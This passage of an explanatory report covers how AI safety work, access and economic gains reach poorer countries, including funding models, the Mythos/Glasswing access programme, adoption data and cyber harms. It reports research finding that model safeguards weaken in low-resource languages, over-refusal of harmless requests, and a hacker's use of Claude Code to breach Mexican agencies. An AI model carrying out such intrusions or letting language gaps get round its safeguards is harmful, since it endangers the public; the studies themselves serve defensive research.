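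The ozone fund had a more dependable income than COVAX, because governments agreed a budget every three years and each industrialised country had an assigned share. COVAX had to raise money while rich countries were already buying the doses. *Business as Usual?* (2022) describes COVAX's design as pooled funding to make vaccines available and shared allocation to make them accessible, but COVAX couldn't allocate doses that others had already bought. *Towards a new model of global health justice* (Jecker, Atuire and Bull, 2022) finds failures of collective action at every stage of vaccine development, so more donations alone would probably not have solved the problem.

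Developing countries also have more power over the ozone fund. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and a vote passes only with a majority of both the developing and the industrialised members. Gavi is one of the partnerships that, along with charities, now help to provide global public goods. Peacock (2022) observes in *Vaccine nationalism will persist* that these organisations are neither elected nor publicly accountable.

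Rich countries also had their own reasons to agree to dependable contributions and equal votes. In 1990, China and India could have cancelled out much of the rich countries' progress by making millions of refrigerators with the old chemicals. Governments set the fund's first budget at $160 million and promised another $80 million if the two countries joined. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Helping to convert refrigerator factories protected rich countries' own people too, while giving away vaccine doses early left fewer doses for them.

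Fixed contributions aren't always necessary. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria relies on voluntary pledges and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, according to the UN. That averages nearly $3 billion a year, so the fund spends about as much each year as Guterres wants for AI in total. But donors could see what the fund bought, such as medicines and mosquito nets, and the diseases were already killing millions of people.

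An AI fund is most likely to get reliable funding for work that also protects the countries that pay, such as helping poorer countries inspect data centres or stop cyberattacks that could spread. Donors are less likely to fund access to scarce chips because they want the chips themselves, as they did vaccines in 2021. Poorer countries also have less bargaining power over frontier AI development than China and India had over the ozone layer, because the leading companies can keep building without their cooperation. A compulsory charge on those companies would therefore need the support of the United States and China.

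## Which safety work reaches everyone and which can be withheld

A fund for AI safety would help poorer countries only if the work it paid for reached them. Some safety work is open to every country once it exists, but owners can withhold much of the rest.

| Safety work | Type of good | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Public | Anyone can read it without using it up |
| Evaluation tools | Public if published, otherwise club | Copies cost almost nothing, but the owner can keep a test secret |
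| Model access for testers | Club | The developer chooses the testers, and one tester's work hardly limits another's |
| Safeguards inside products | Club | They come with the product, and the developer decides where it is sold and which languages to protect |
| Incident data | Public if published, otherwise club | A record of a failure can inform any number of readers, but a company can hide it |
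| Cyber defence: AI models that find flaws | Club | Many organisations can use the same model, but its developer can refuse them |
| Cyber defence: specialists' time | Private | Someone securing one bank can't secure another at the same moment |
| Cyber defence: published software fixes | Public | Everyone who runs the software can install the fix |

### Research, tests and incident data

Published research comes closest to the textbook definition of a public good, although applying it still takes skilled people and computing time. Companies also choose which findings to publish.

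An evaluation tool is usually a set of questions for a model and a way of marking its answers. Testers have good reasons to keep some of these tests secret. A developer could train its model on published questions, which would make the score meaningless, and a test for dangerous knowledge may contain some of that knowledge. When a test is secret, other countries can benefit only from its results.

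Developers decide who can test their unreleased models. In April 2026, Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos Preview, a new model with strong hacking abilities. The institute published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The findings are a public good because any country can read them. But access to the model was a club good, and a country outside the club can't investigate its own questions, such as whether the model behaves differently in Amharic.

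A company may hide incident data to protect its reputation, avoid lawsuits or stop criminals from learning about a flaw it hasn't fixed. Or it may share the data only within a group, as banks do with reports of cyberattacks. Once the flaw is fixed, keeping the data within a small group wastes much of their value, because they would be as useful to the hundredth reader as to the first.

Whole AI systems can be open too. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international initiative, certifies open software, data, standards and content that meet its safeguards and support the UN's development goals. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, that no AI system had yet been certified. An AI system depends on training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as well as code, and publishing all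 of them could make misuse easier.

An open licence doesn't mean everyone can use a system. Published weights are a public good in the economic sense, because anyone can copy them, but the computing time to run them is a private good. A health ministry would get the weights for free but still have to pay for the computers. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend support for training data in local languages, and want countries to develop their own ability to test and audit these systems before adopting them.

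### Safeguards in languages with little training data

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. A user in Ghana gets this safeguard along with the chatbot, but how well it works may depend on the language she uses.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the same 75 prompts in English and five other languages. None of the English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%). The rate was 6.7% in Tagalog and 10.7% in both Swahili and Bengali. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0013), but that calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, even though they came from translations of the same 75 prompts. Software translated the prompts, and a small AI model judged the answers with no native speakers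 checking its judgments.

A 2023 test of GPT-4 found a much larger gap. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), safeguards failed for 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, meaning those with little text to train on, and for less than 15% in high-resource languages. The 79% counts every request that got past the safeguards in at least one of several languages, so the rate for any single language was lower. The two tests also used different models and prompts, so the difference between 79% and 9.3% doesn't measure progress. The review finds that safeguards generally weaken as the amount of training text falls.

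*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers. Safety ratings for the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from models refusing harmless requests in less common scripts, so the low figure doesn't mean that most answers were dangerous. But unnecessary refusals can also do harm, for example if a parent asks about a child's fever and gets no help.

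In 2025, government institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, the UK and Kenya jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They also found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language, as well as with the type of harm. Automated judges varied in how well they matched human reviewers, which is a reason for caution about results like those for Llama.

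Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dates from 2024, and the best models of 2026 may do better. But schools and clinics with little money are likely to choose small, cheap models, so their weaknesses matter a great deal to poorer countries.

### Why protection built in English may not transfer

A model can understand a harmful request in another language without having learned to refuse it in that language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the "refusal signal", a pattern of activity inside a model associated with refusing, using harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, less than 10% of the English signal remained.

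The models seemed to identify what the prompts were about. Literal translations and culturally adapted versions had almost the same internal representations, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers suggest that the models represented the harmful ideas, but that these didn't reach the mechanism that triggers a refusal. A weak refusal signal doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, because a model might reply with something useless instead.

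*AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which presents a set of safety tests in Albanian, points out that dangerous language also differs between cultures. In Kenya, for example, the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots") can describe a pattern on cloth or be a call to drive out other ethnic groups. A safeguard trained on American hate speech is unlikely to distinguish between the two uses.

A developer that tests only in English may never notice the problem. It would have seen no unsafe answers among the 75 in the Llama test and concluded nothing needed fixing. It also has little commercial reason to look further if few of its customers speak Twi. Speakers of small languages can therefore miss out on a safeguard even though nobody decided to exclude them.

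Developers can narrow the gap. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that a method called Soteria substantially reduced unsafe answers from several models, including in Bengali, Telugu and Tamil. But someone has to apply such a method to each model and check the results with speakers of each language.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

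Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. The company reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* calls this approach "differential access".

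At first, the members were mostly American. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, along with more than 40 other organisations and the US government. TechCentral, a South African news site, included JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup among the banks that had or reportedly had access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, an average of up to about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so members.

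By late April, Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, had applied to join and was in talks with Anthropic, while most of the country's other banks remained outside. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to admit British financial institutions. In May, Japan's three largest banks were due to become the first Japanese members, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*.

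On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. They included power and water suppliers, healthcare organisations and maintainers of widely used software. A few Indian organisations also gained access, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* doesn't name them.

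Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack on them could affect protects many people per partner, but it gives small countries low priority. Malawi has about 22 million people, so its national electricity company could never serve 100 million.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. After the government lifted the order, Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Some early Glasswing members kept access to Mythos Preview throughout, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos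 Still Have Access After US Order*.

During the shutdown, India asked the United States for assurances against abrupt cut-offs, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). In July, the Indian government was still negotiating for access to Mythos. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was using substitutes with about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reported that CERT-In had gained access by early November, seven months after the first partners, and planned to begin slowly.

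The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the June order exposed the risk of depending on American frontier AI, and that other countries may turn to Chinese systems instead. India's request for assurances suggests that its government saw the same risk. A smaller country would have much less to offer in return for such assurances.

### What countries outside Glasswing missed

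The value of membership depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models anyone could use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills, finding a flaw and writing an exploit to take advantage of it. On an index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months.

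Epoch AI found it less clear how much Mythos Preview helps to find flaws in practice. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

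So outsiders with enough money and staff could probably have done much of the searching for flaws with other models. They lost more by not having access to exploit writing, which also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real and decide which ones to fix first. Attackers would want that skill most, so Anthropic had a safety reason to restrict it. Capitec's chief executive, Graham Lee, praised Anthropic for giving defenders a head start, though his bank was still waiting for access.

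Countries outside the programme were safer as long as criminals didn't have the model, and they could also install the fixes that members published. Anthropic said that members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that the main bottleneck was checking and fixing them. A bank in Zambia that runs the same operating system as JPMorgan gets the same fix. But a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so a bank that takes three months to install it may be in more danger than before the fix came out. Members' searches also wouldn't find flaws in software that only the Zambian bank uses.

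The head start was also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months of June, possibly without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, CERT-In gained access only about a month before such models might start to appear, and organisations still without access had even less time to prepare.

### Safety work that also makes AI more powerful

Mythos Preview was hard to share safely because the same ability helps both defenders and attackers. Safety research has a related problem because some methods that make AI safer also make it more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement", and they distinguish between safety work that can be separated from capability research and work that can't.

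| Mostly separable from capability | Entangled with capability |
|---|---|
| Incident response protocols | Alignment methods |
| Audit and documentation tools | Scalable oversight |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Improvements in reliability |
| Basic safety tests | Tests that need advanced AI reasoning |

A plan for responding to an AI incident tells a ministry whom to call and which systems to disconnect. Another country could copy the plan without learning how to build a better model. The same is true of an audit that checks whether a hospital's software treats patients equally.

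Governments may have reason to withhold alignment methods from rivals, because these methods can also make models more capable. Training on human feedback, for instance, taught models to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful ones, which made them far more useful to customers. A government that gave this method to a rival would have helped the rival build a better product, and perhaps a better military system.

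Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. One approach is to train another AI system to find mistakes in that work. Its criticism helps human supervisors, but developers can also use it to train the original system to do better. Better oversight methods can therefore speed up the development of the systems they were meant to control.

A state may withhold safety work that also advances AI capabilities if it fears a rival's capabilities more than an accident. Poorer countries can then lose access even if they aren't the rival, because the state may worry that a method shared with fifty countries will reach the one it wants to exclude. The overlap between safety and capability work also allows what researchers call "safety-washing", in which a developer describes capability work as safety work. A company could then claim credit for contributing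 to a shared good while mainly improving its product.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing the main principles while keeping sensitive details secret, or using trusted intermediaries. For example, an intermediary could run a secret test on a model that Kenya wanted to buy and give Kenya only the result. Countries that have advanced AI but take no part in the rivalry could also supply safety work to others, although the leading AI states are currently rivals.

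### When a withheld tool still protects everyone

A secret safety tool can still produce a public good, just as a patented vaccine can help eradicate a disease. If a company uses a secret method to prevent a worldwide disaster, it protects people in Chad along with everyone else.

How much a safety method protects outsiders depends on who else needs it. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a global disaster this year, for a total risk of about 2%. One invents a method that halves its own risk.

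| What happens to the method | Approximate total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody invents it | 2% |
| The inventor keeps it secret | 1.5% |
| Both developers use it | 1% |
| Both use it, and it helps a third company build a model with a 0.5% risk | 1.5% |

In this example, keeping the method secret gives the world half of the possible benefit. Sharing it is better unless doing so creates new dangers. If the method is useful enough to let a third company enter the race with a risk above 0.5%, the world would have been safer if the inventor had kept it secret. A poorer country might therefore benefit from secrecy, but it would have to trust the inventor's claim that the method works.

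This reply works only for disasters that would cross borders. If a company has a method that makes safeguards work in Hausa, but keeps it secret and doesn't use it in its own products, Hausa speakers get no protection from it. They need either a developer to apply the method in their language, or the method and people who can use it.

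## Whether the economic gains reach poorer countries

AI can raise incomes only where people use it, and people in poorer countries use it much less than people in rich ones. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report estimated that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but less than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Use has risen in almost every country since then, but the gap hasn't narrowed.

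### Who uses AI

Microsoft's comparison is the widest, covering 147 economies. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in each period, and groups countries as Global North and Global South rather than by income. The figures up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The figures for April to June come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on Microsoft's next release.

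| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | North's rate ÷ South's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| July to December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

In its report on early 2026, Microsoft described AI adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North, based on a gain of 2.8 percentage points there and 1.3 in the South. But relative to where each started, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, so the ratio between them barely changed. Because the South has far more people, the average adoption rates in the two regions imply that more than two-thirds of the world's AI users live there.

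Individual countries differ much more than the averages do. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, gives second-quarter rates of 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore and 13.4% for Thailand. (The Chinese report's figure of 70.1% for the Emirates is from the previous quarter.) *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* (Davison, 2026) puts South Africa's rate at 23.1% in early 2026, the highest of any African country measured.

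The gap between income groups is wider still. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Since fewer than a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, about one person in 600 there was using ChatGPT. These figures are more than a year old and cover only one product, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China.

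### What the usage figures miss

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous data on its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a further adjustment for mobile use. The estimates therefore depend most on these adjustments where people go online mainly by phone, as they do in many poorer countries. Coverage is also weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

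The measure counts someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months the same as someone who uses it all day. It also leaves out predictive AI, such as weather models, and would probably miss a farmer who gets AI-generated advice through a voice call on a basic phone.

Surveys of businesses are also incomplete. The World Bank found that about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The gap is wider when the count includes larger firms and other kinds of AI. In October 2026, the World Bank reported that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the difference is greater for advanced uses. The six-country survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, but more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income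 countries are self-employed.

Poor internet access explains part of the difference in AI use. About 66% of people in the Global South are online, compared with 90% in the North. If the South had the North's internet access, and the same share of its internet users still used AI, its rate of AI use in early 2026 would have been about 21% rather than 15%, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is generous because people still offline probably have less money and schooling than those already online.

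Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where most people speak languages with little training data, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. The shortage of data also weakens safeguards in those languages.

### A Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone

Usage figures can't show whether AI benefits the people who use it. Randomised trials are better for this, because chance decides who gets the tool.

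Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI tested a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). The trial enrolled 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classes, half of which used Gemini. The researchers asked teachers in those classes to use it in half their lessons for eight weeks, up to 12 hours in total.

Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, which would move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile. The comparison includes pupils who never used Gemini, so it measures the effect of offering the tutor to a class. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.029) but imprecise, with a likely range of about 0.03 to 0.49.

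Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress. Eight weeks of tutoring can match a year of school partly because pupils in many poor countries learn little in a year. Stronger pupils gained the most, so the tutor may have widened gaps within classes.

Google helped run this trial of its own product, although the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the end, but only 1,423 had complete data. All 12 schools were in one district, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gains last.

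Many schools couldn't run the same lessons. The World Bank reports that in rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. A tutor called Rori avoids some of these problems by teaching mathematics through text messages on basic phones. In Ghana, pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, for about $5 each. But pupils still had to be able to read to use Rori, and 89% of 10-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can't understand a simple text.

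### Trials in health care, business and farming

In Kenya, a randomised trial at 40 health facilities tested PROMPTS, a service that answers mothers' questions by text message. The World Bank reports that mothers with access to it learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. These are steps towards better health, but they don't establish that fewer mothers or babies died. PROMPTS also sends routine advice, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of the AI.

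Worldwide, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. Some tools that worked in testing have failed in clinics. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests.

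The main small-business trial tested an AI assistant on WhatsApp with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, offering advice on stock, customers and marketing. It found no effect on average. Only entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow and applying it.

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana needed less judgment to benefit from AI weather forecasts, which helped them decide how much to plant and spend. In the largest effects the World Bank reports, some farmers raised their farm spending by a third, while others saved $560.

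In trials in richer countries, AI often helps less experienced workers most, including in customer support and writing. The Kenyan and Sierra Leonean results were the opposite, although a pupil learning mathematics and a shop owner have different problems from a call-centre worker with a manager and a fixed task. If AI mainly helps people who already have skills and good judgment, poorer countries will gain less from the same tool.

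### Three explanations of why countries stay poor

Better lessons and forecasts can improve lives in a poor country without helping it catch up with rich ones. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) examines this difference using three schools of development economics, each with its own explanation of what holds countries back. AI looks helpful under some of these explanations and harmful under others.

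| School | Main obstacle to growth | How AI could help | How AI could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Disease, heat, poor soils and distance from ports | New medicines, diagnosis, hardier crops and forecasts | Its energy use could worsen climate change |
| Institutions | Rulers who take wealth instead of helping to create it | Better tax collection and checks on public spending | Rulers could need their citizens less |
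| Trade-led growth | Too few jobs in productive export industries | New digital services | Automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour |

AI looks most promising against geographic obstacles, because many of them involve missing information. Neglected tropical diseases, for example, cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. AI could make it cheaper to search for treatments. But companies will still prefer to work on diseases with paying customers unless governments or donors change their incentives, and patients will need clinics that can deliver any new medicine.

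The institutional school, associated with the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, puts more weight on who holds power. People invest when they expect to keep what they earn, and much less when an official can take it. AI can find unpaid taxes, but it can't make a government collect them from the president's allies. AI may also weaken a pressure that has improved governments in the past. Rulers who needed productive workers had a reason to educate them and listen to their demands, and a ruler who could replace them with machines would have less reason to do either. Surveillance and the minerals trade could also strengthen bad governments.

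The third school points to Britain, South Korea and Taiwan, which developed as workers moved from farms into factories that sold abroad. Factories become more productive as their workers and managers learn, and those in poor countries have tended to catch up with the world's most productive factories even where institutions were weak. This path was already getting harder to follow before generative AI. If robots make shirts in Ohio as cheaply as workers do in Dhaka, a company has less reason to build its next factory in Bangladesh.

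Rethink Priorities concludes that the obstacles AI can most clearly reduce may not be the ones that most limit long-run growth. Economists call an obstacle "binding" if removing others makes little difference while it remains. Suppose a factory could make 1,200 shirts a week, but the local port can ship only 1,000. Better health care would make the workers healthier and might raise the factory's capacity to 1,500, but the factory would still export only 1,000.

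Rethink Priorities cites mobile money in East Africa as an example of the same pattern. M-PESA reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker.

For AI to help poor countries catch up, Rethink Priorities thinks three conditions would have to hold together:

- Geography is the main obstacle to growth.
- AI doesn't make institutions much worse.
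- Manufacturing remains a route to growth, or something else replaces it.

It expresses doubt that all three hold. The first condition seems too strict, since most poor countries face several obstacles at once. A healthier workforce could add to growth even if weak courts held the economy back more. The analysis also relies on argument without an economic model, so it can't show whether the harm to institutions and exports would outweigh the gains in health and farming.

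The World Bank is more hopeful because it sees scarce expertise as a major obstacle in itself. A country may need decades to train enough doctors, accountants and agricultural advisers, and AI could supply some of their knowledge much sooner. In the foreword to the 2026 report, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, tells developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. But the Bank and Rethink Priorities both accept that AI works poorly without electricity, skills and capable institutions, so they disagree mostly about how much AI can do before these improve.

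### Jobs already affected

So far, researchers have found narrow effects on employment in poorer countries. Studies cited by the World Bank found that advertisements for some office jobs in China and India fell after generative AI arrived. In India, the fall was in white-collar occupations where AI can do much of the work and adds little to what people do. Entry-level openings fell most in both countries. Fewer advertisements don't necessarily mean that companies dismissed anyone, but they may leave new graduates without a first job.

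Outsourcing is the export industry most exposed to AI. India and the Philippines have created many jobs in call centres, data processing and back-office work for foreign companies. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Companies can drop freelancers more easily than a call centre with a long contract, so this figure suggests a risk to jobs in Manila and Bengaluru but does not measure losses there. Other studies find no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggest that AI could increase it by making workers abroad more productive.

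Some exporters in developing countries are gaining from AI. These countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. In South Asia, industries in which AI can do more of the work are also attracting more international partnerships. These gains favour countries that already have factories or software companies, and none of the five leading hardware exporters is a low-income country.

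### Jobs at risk and the fear of losing professional work

Exposure estimates ask which jobs AI could do, not which jobs employers have cut. Researchers break each occupation into tasks and judge how many of them generative AI could perform. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) gives these shares of existing jobs:

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
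|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Likely to become more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs at risk because more of their people farm, sell goods or do manual work. In a country with 20 million workers, these averages would mean 900,000 jobs at risk (4.5%) and 3.2 million that AI could improve (16%). These figures are not forecasts, because an employer may keep a clerk who costs less than the software, or a foreign client may automate a job that the local employer would have kept.

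The jobs at risk also matter for more than their number, because they include many of the office jobs that let families enter the middle class. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* warned of "premature deprofessionalization", in which professional jobs could stop growing while a country is still poor. The term adapts an older idea, premature deindustrialisation, in which the same happens to factory jobs. If AI took over basic accounting and programming, Kenya might never develop as many accountants and programmers as richer countries did later in their development.

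The fall in entry-level job advertisements is only early evidence for this forecast. Cheaper software could also create new demand for programmers. But if factory and office exports both shrank, the Bank expects most of the remaining jobs to be in farming and low-skilled services, which have rarely made a country rich.

### What would make incomes converge or diverge

Poorer countries can gain from AI and still fall further behind. In its most optimistic scenario, the World Bank estimates that AI would raise potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Potential growth is how fast an economy can expand when it fully uses its workers and equipment.

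Those figures are for whole economies, but poorer countries often have to share their growth among a fast-growing population. The table applies the Bank's figures to a rich country whose population grows by 0.3% a year and a poorer one whose population grows by 2.5%, as in much of Africa.

| | Rich country: economy | Rich country: per person | Poorer country: economy | Poorer country: per person |
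|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI boost | 1.2% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Most optimistic AI scenario | 3.6% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 2.3% |

In this scenario, AI makes incomes in the poorer country grow faster, but people there go from slowly catching up with the rich country to falling behind it. To keep pace, the poorer economy would have to grow by about 5.9% a year, so AI would have to add 1.8 percentage points to growth instead of 0.8. A country with slower population growth, such as India, could keep catching up, although more slowly than without AI.

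The size of the boost depends first on adoption. The Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of that gap to wider adoption. Electricity, internet access and better models in local languages could therefore make a large difference. But people would also have to use AI for more than searches and translation, and businesses would have to reorganise around it. In China, the largest gains have gone to companies that were already highly productive and in regions with good infrastructure.

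To catch up with richer countries, poorer countries also need something to sell abroad. If companies use AI to make their call-center workers in Manila more productive, the Philippines could win more contracts, but if they use it to replace those workers, the country loses the wages and training the jobs provided. The Philippines could use AI as widely as the United States and still lose its foreign customers.

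Who owns the AI also affects how much a poorer country gains. When a Kenyan business saves $100 with an AI tool and pays a foreign supplier $20 for it, Kenya is $80 better off. If the supplier has no serious competitor and can charge $90, most of the gain leaves the country. Competition between models, including open-weight ones, would keep more of it in Kenya. Within a country, a government can tax the winners and support those who lose their jobs. But the World Bank points out that no established institution does this between countries on a large scale, and benefit-sharing schemes are still mostly proposals.

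## Who is exposed to the harms

A country can miss most of the gains from AI and still suffer its harms. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the risks to fall disproportionately on countries with fewer resources to absorb shocks. Claims like this combine exposure (how likely a harm is to reach a country), severity (how much damage it does there), and recovery (how quickly and fully the country returns to normal).

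### Exposure, severity and recovery

Two invented countries show why the difference matters.

| | Rich country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | $2 trillion | $20 billion |
| Chance of a major cyberattack this year | 20% | 5% |
| Damage per day, as a share of annual GDP | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Days until services return | 10 | 40 |
| **Loss if the attack happens** | 0.1% of GDP | 1.6% of GDP |
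| **Average loss per year** | 0.02% of GDP ($400 million) | 0.08% of GDP ($16 million) |

The rich country is four times as likely to suffer an attack and on average loses 25 times as much money. But the poorer country loses four times as large a share of its income, which is usually a better guide to hardship. It could halve that loss by preventing half the attacks or by restoring services in 20 days instead of 40.

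### The 2022 attack on Costa Rica

On 17 April 2022, a criminal group called Conti began attacking the Costa Rican government with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A second wave followed on 31 May, apparently from another group, Hive. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a database of cyber law cases, counts 27 public institutions among the targets, including the finance ministry and the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The government shut down its tax and customs systems and declared a national emergency. By 6 June, the health service had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, or 7% of the total, according to Q Costa Rica.

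The disruption lasted 56 days and cost about $30 million a day, for a total of $1.6 billion, or 2.3% of GDP, according to *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, a World Bank study by Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024). The same loss would have been about 0.006% of GDP in the United States. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law cited a figure of $38 million a day during the crisis, which over 56 days would come to $2.1 billion, or about 3% of GDP. Both figures are estimates, and some of the lost activity, such as delayed imports, may have resumed later.

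Costa Rica was an upper-middle-income country at the time, and the World Bank moved it into the high-income group in 2025. Because it had already put its taxes, customs and medical records online, it suffered more than a country that still did this work on paper would have. The National Cyber Security Index's *Costa Rica* (2026) gave the country 61.67 points out of 100 in August 2026, which ranked it 71st. The index measures whether a country has the right laws, agencies and plans, so the score doesn't show how quickly Costa Rica could restore its services after another attack.

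### AI-aided attacks on Mexico and Ghana

Conti attacked Costa Rica months before ChatGPT was released, but more recent attackers have had AI to help them. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single hacker used GPT-4.1 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. The security company Gambit Security found that Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote commands. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, according to Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records, but Dataconomy reports that Mexican authorities gave conflicting statements about the scope of the breach.

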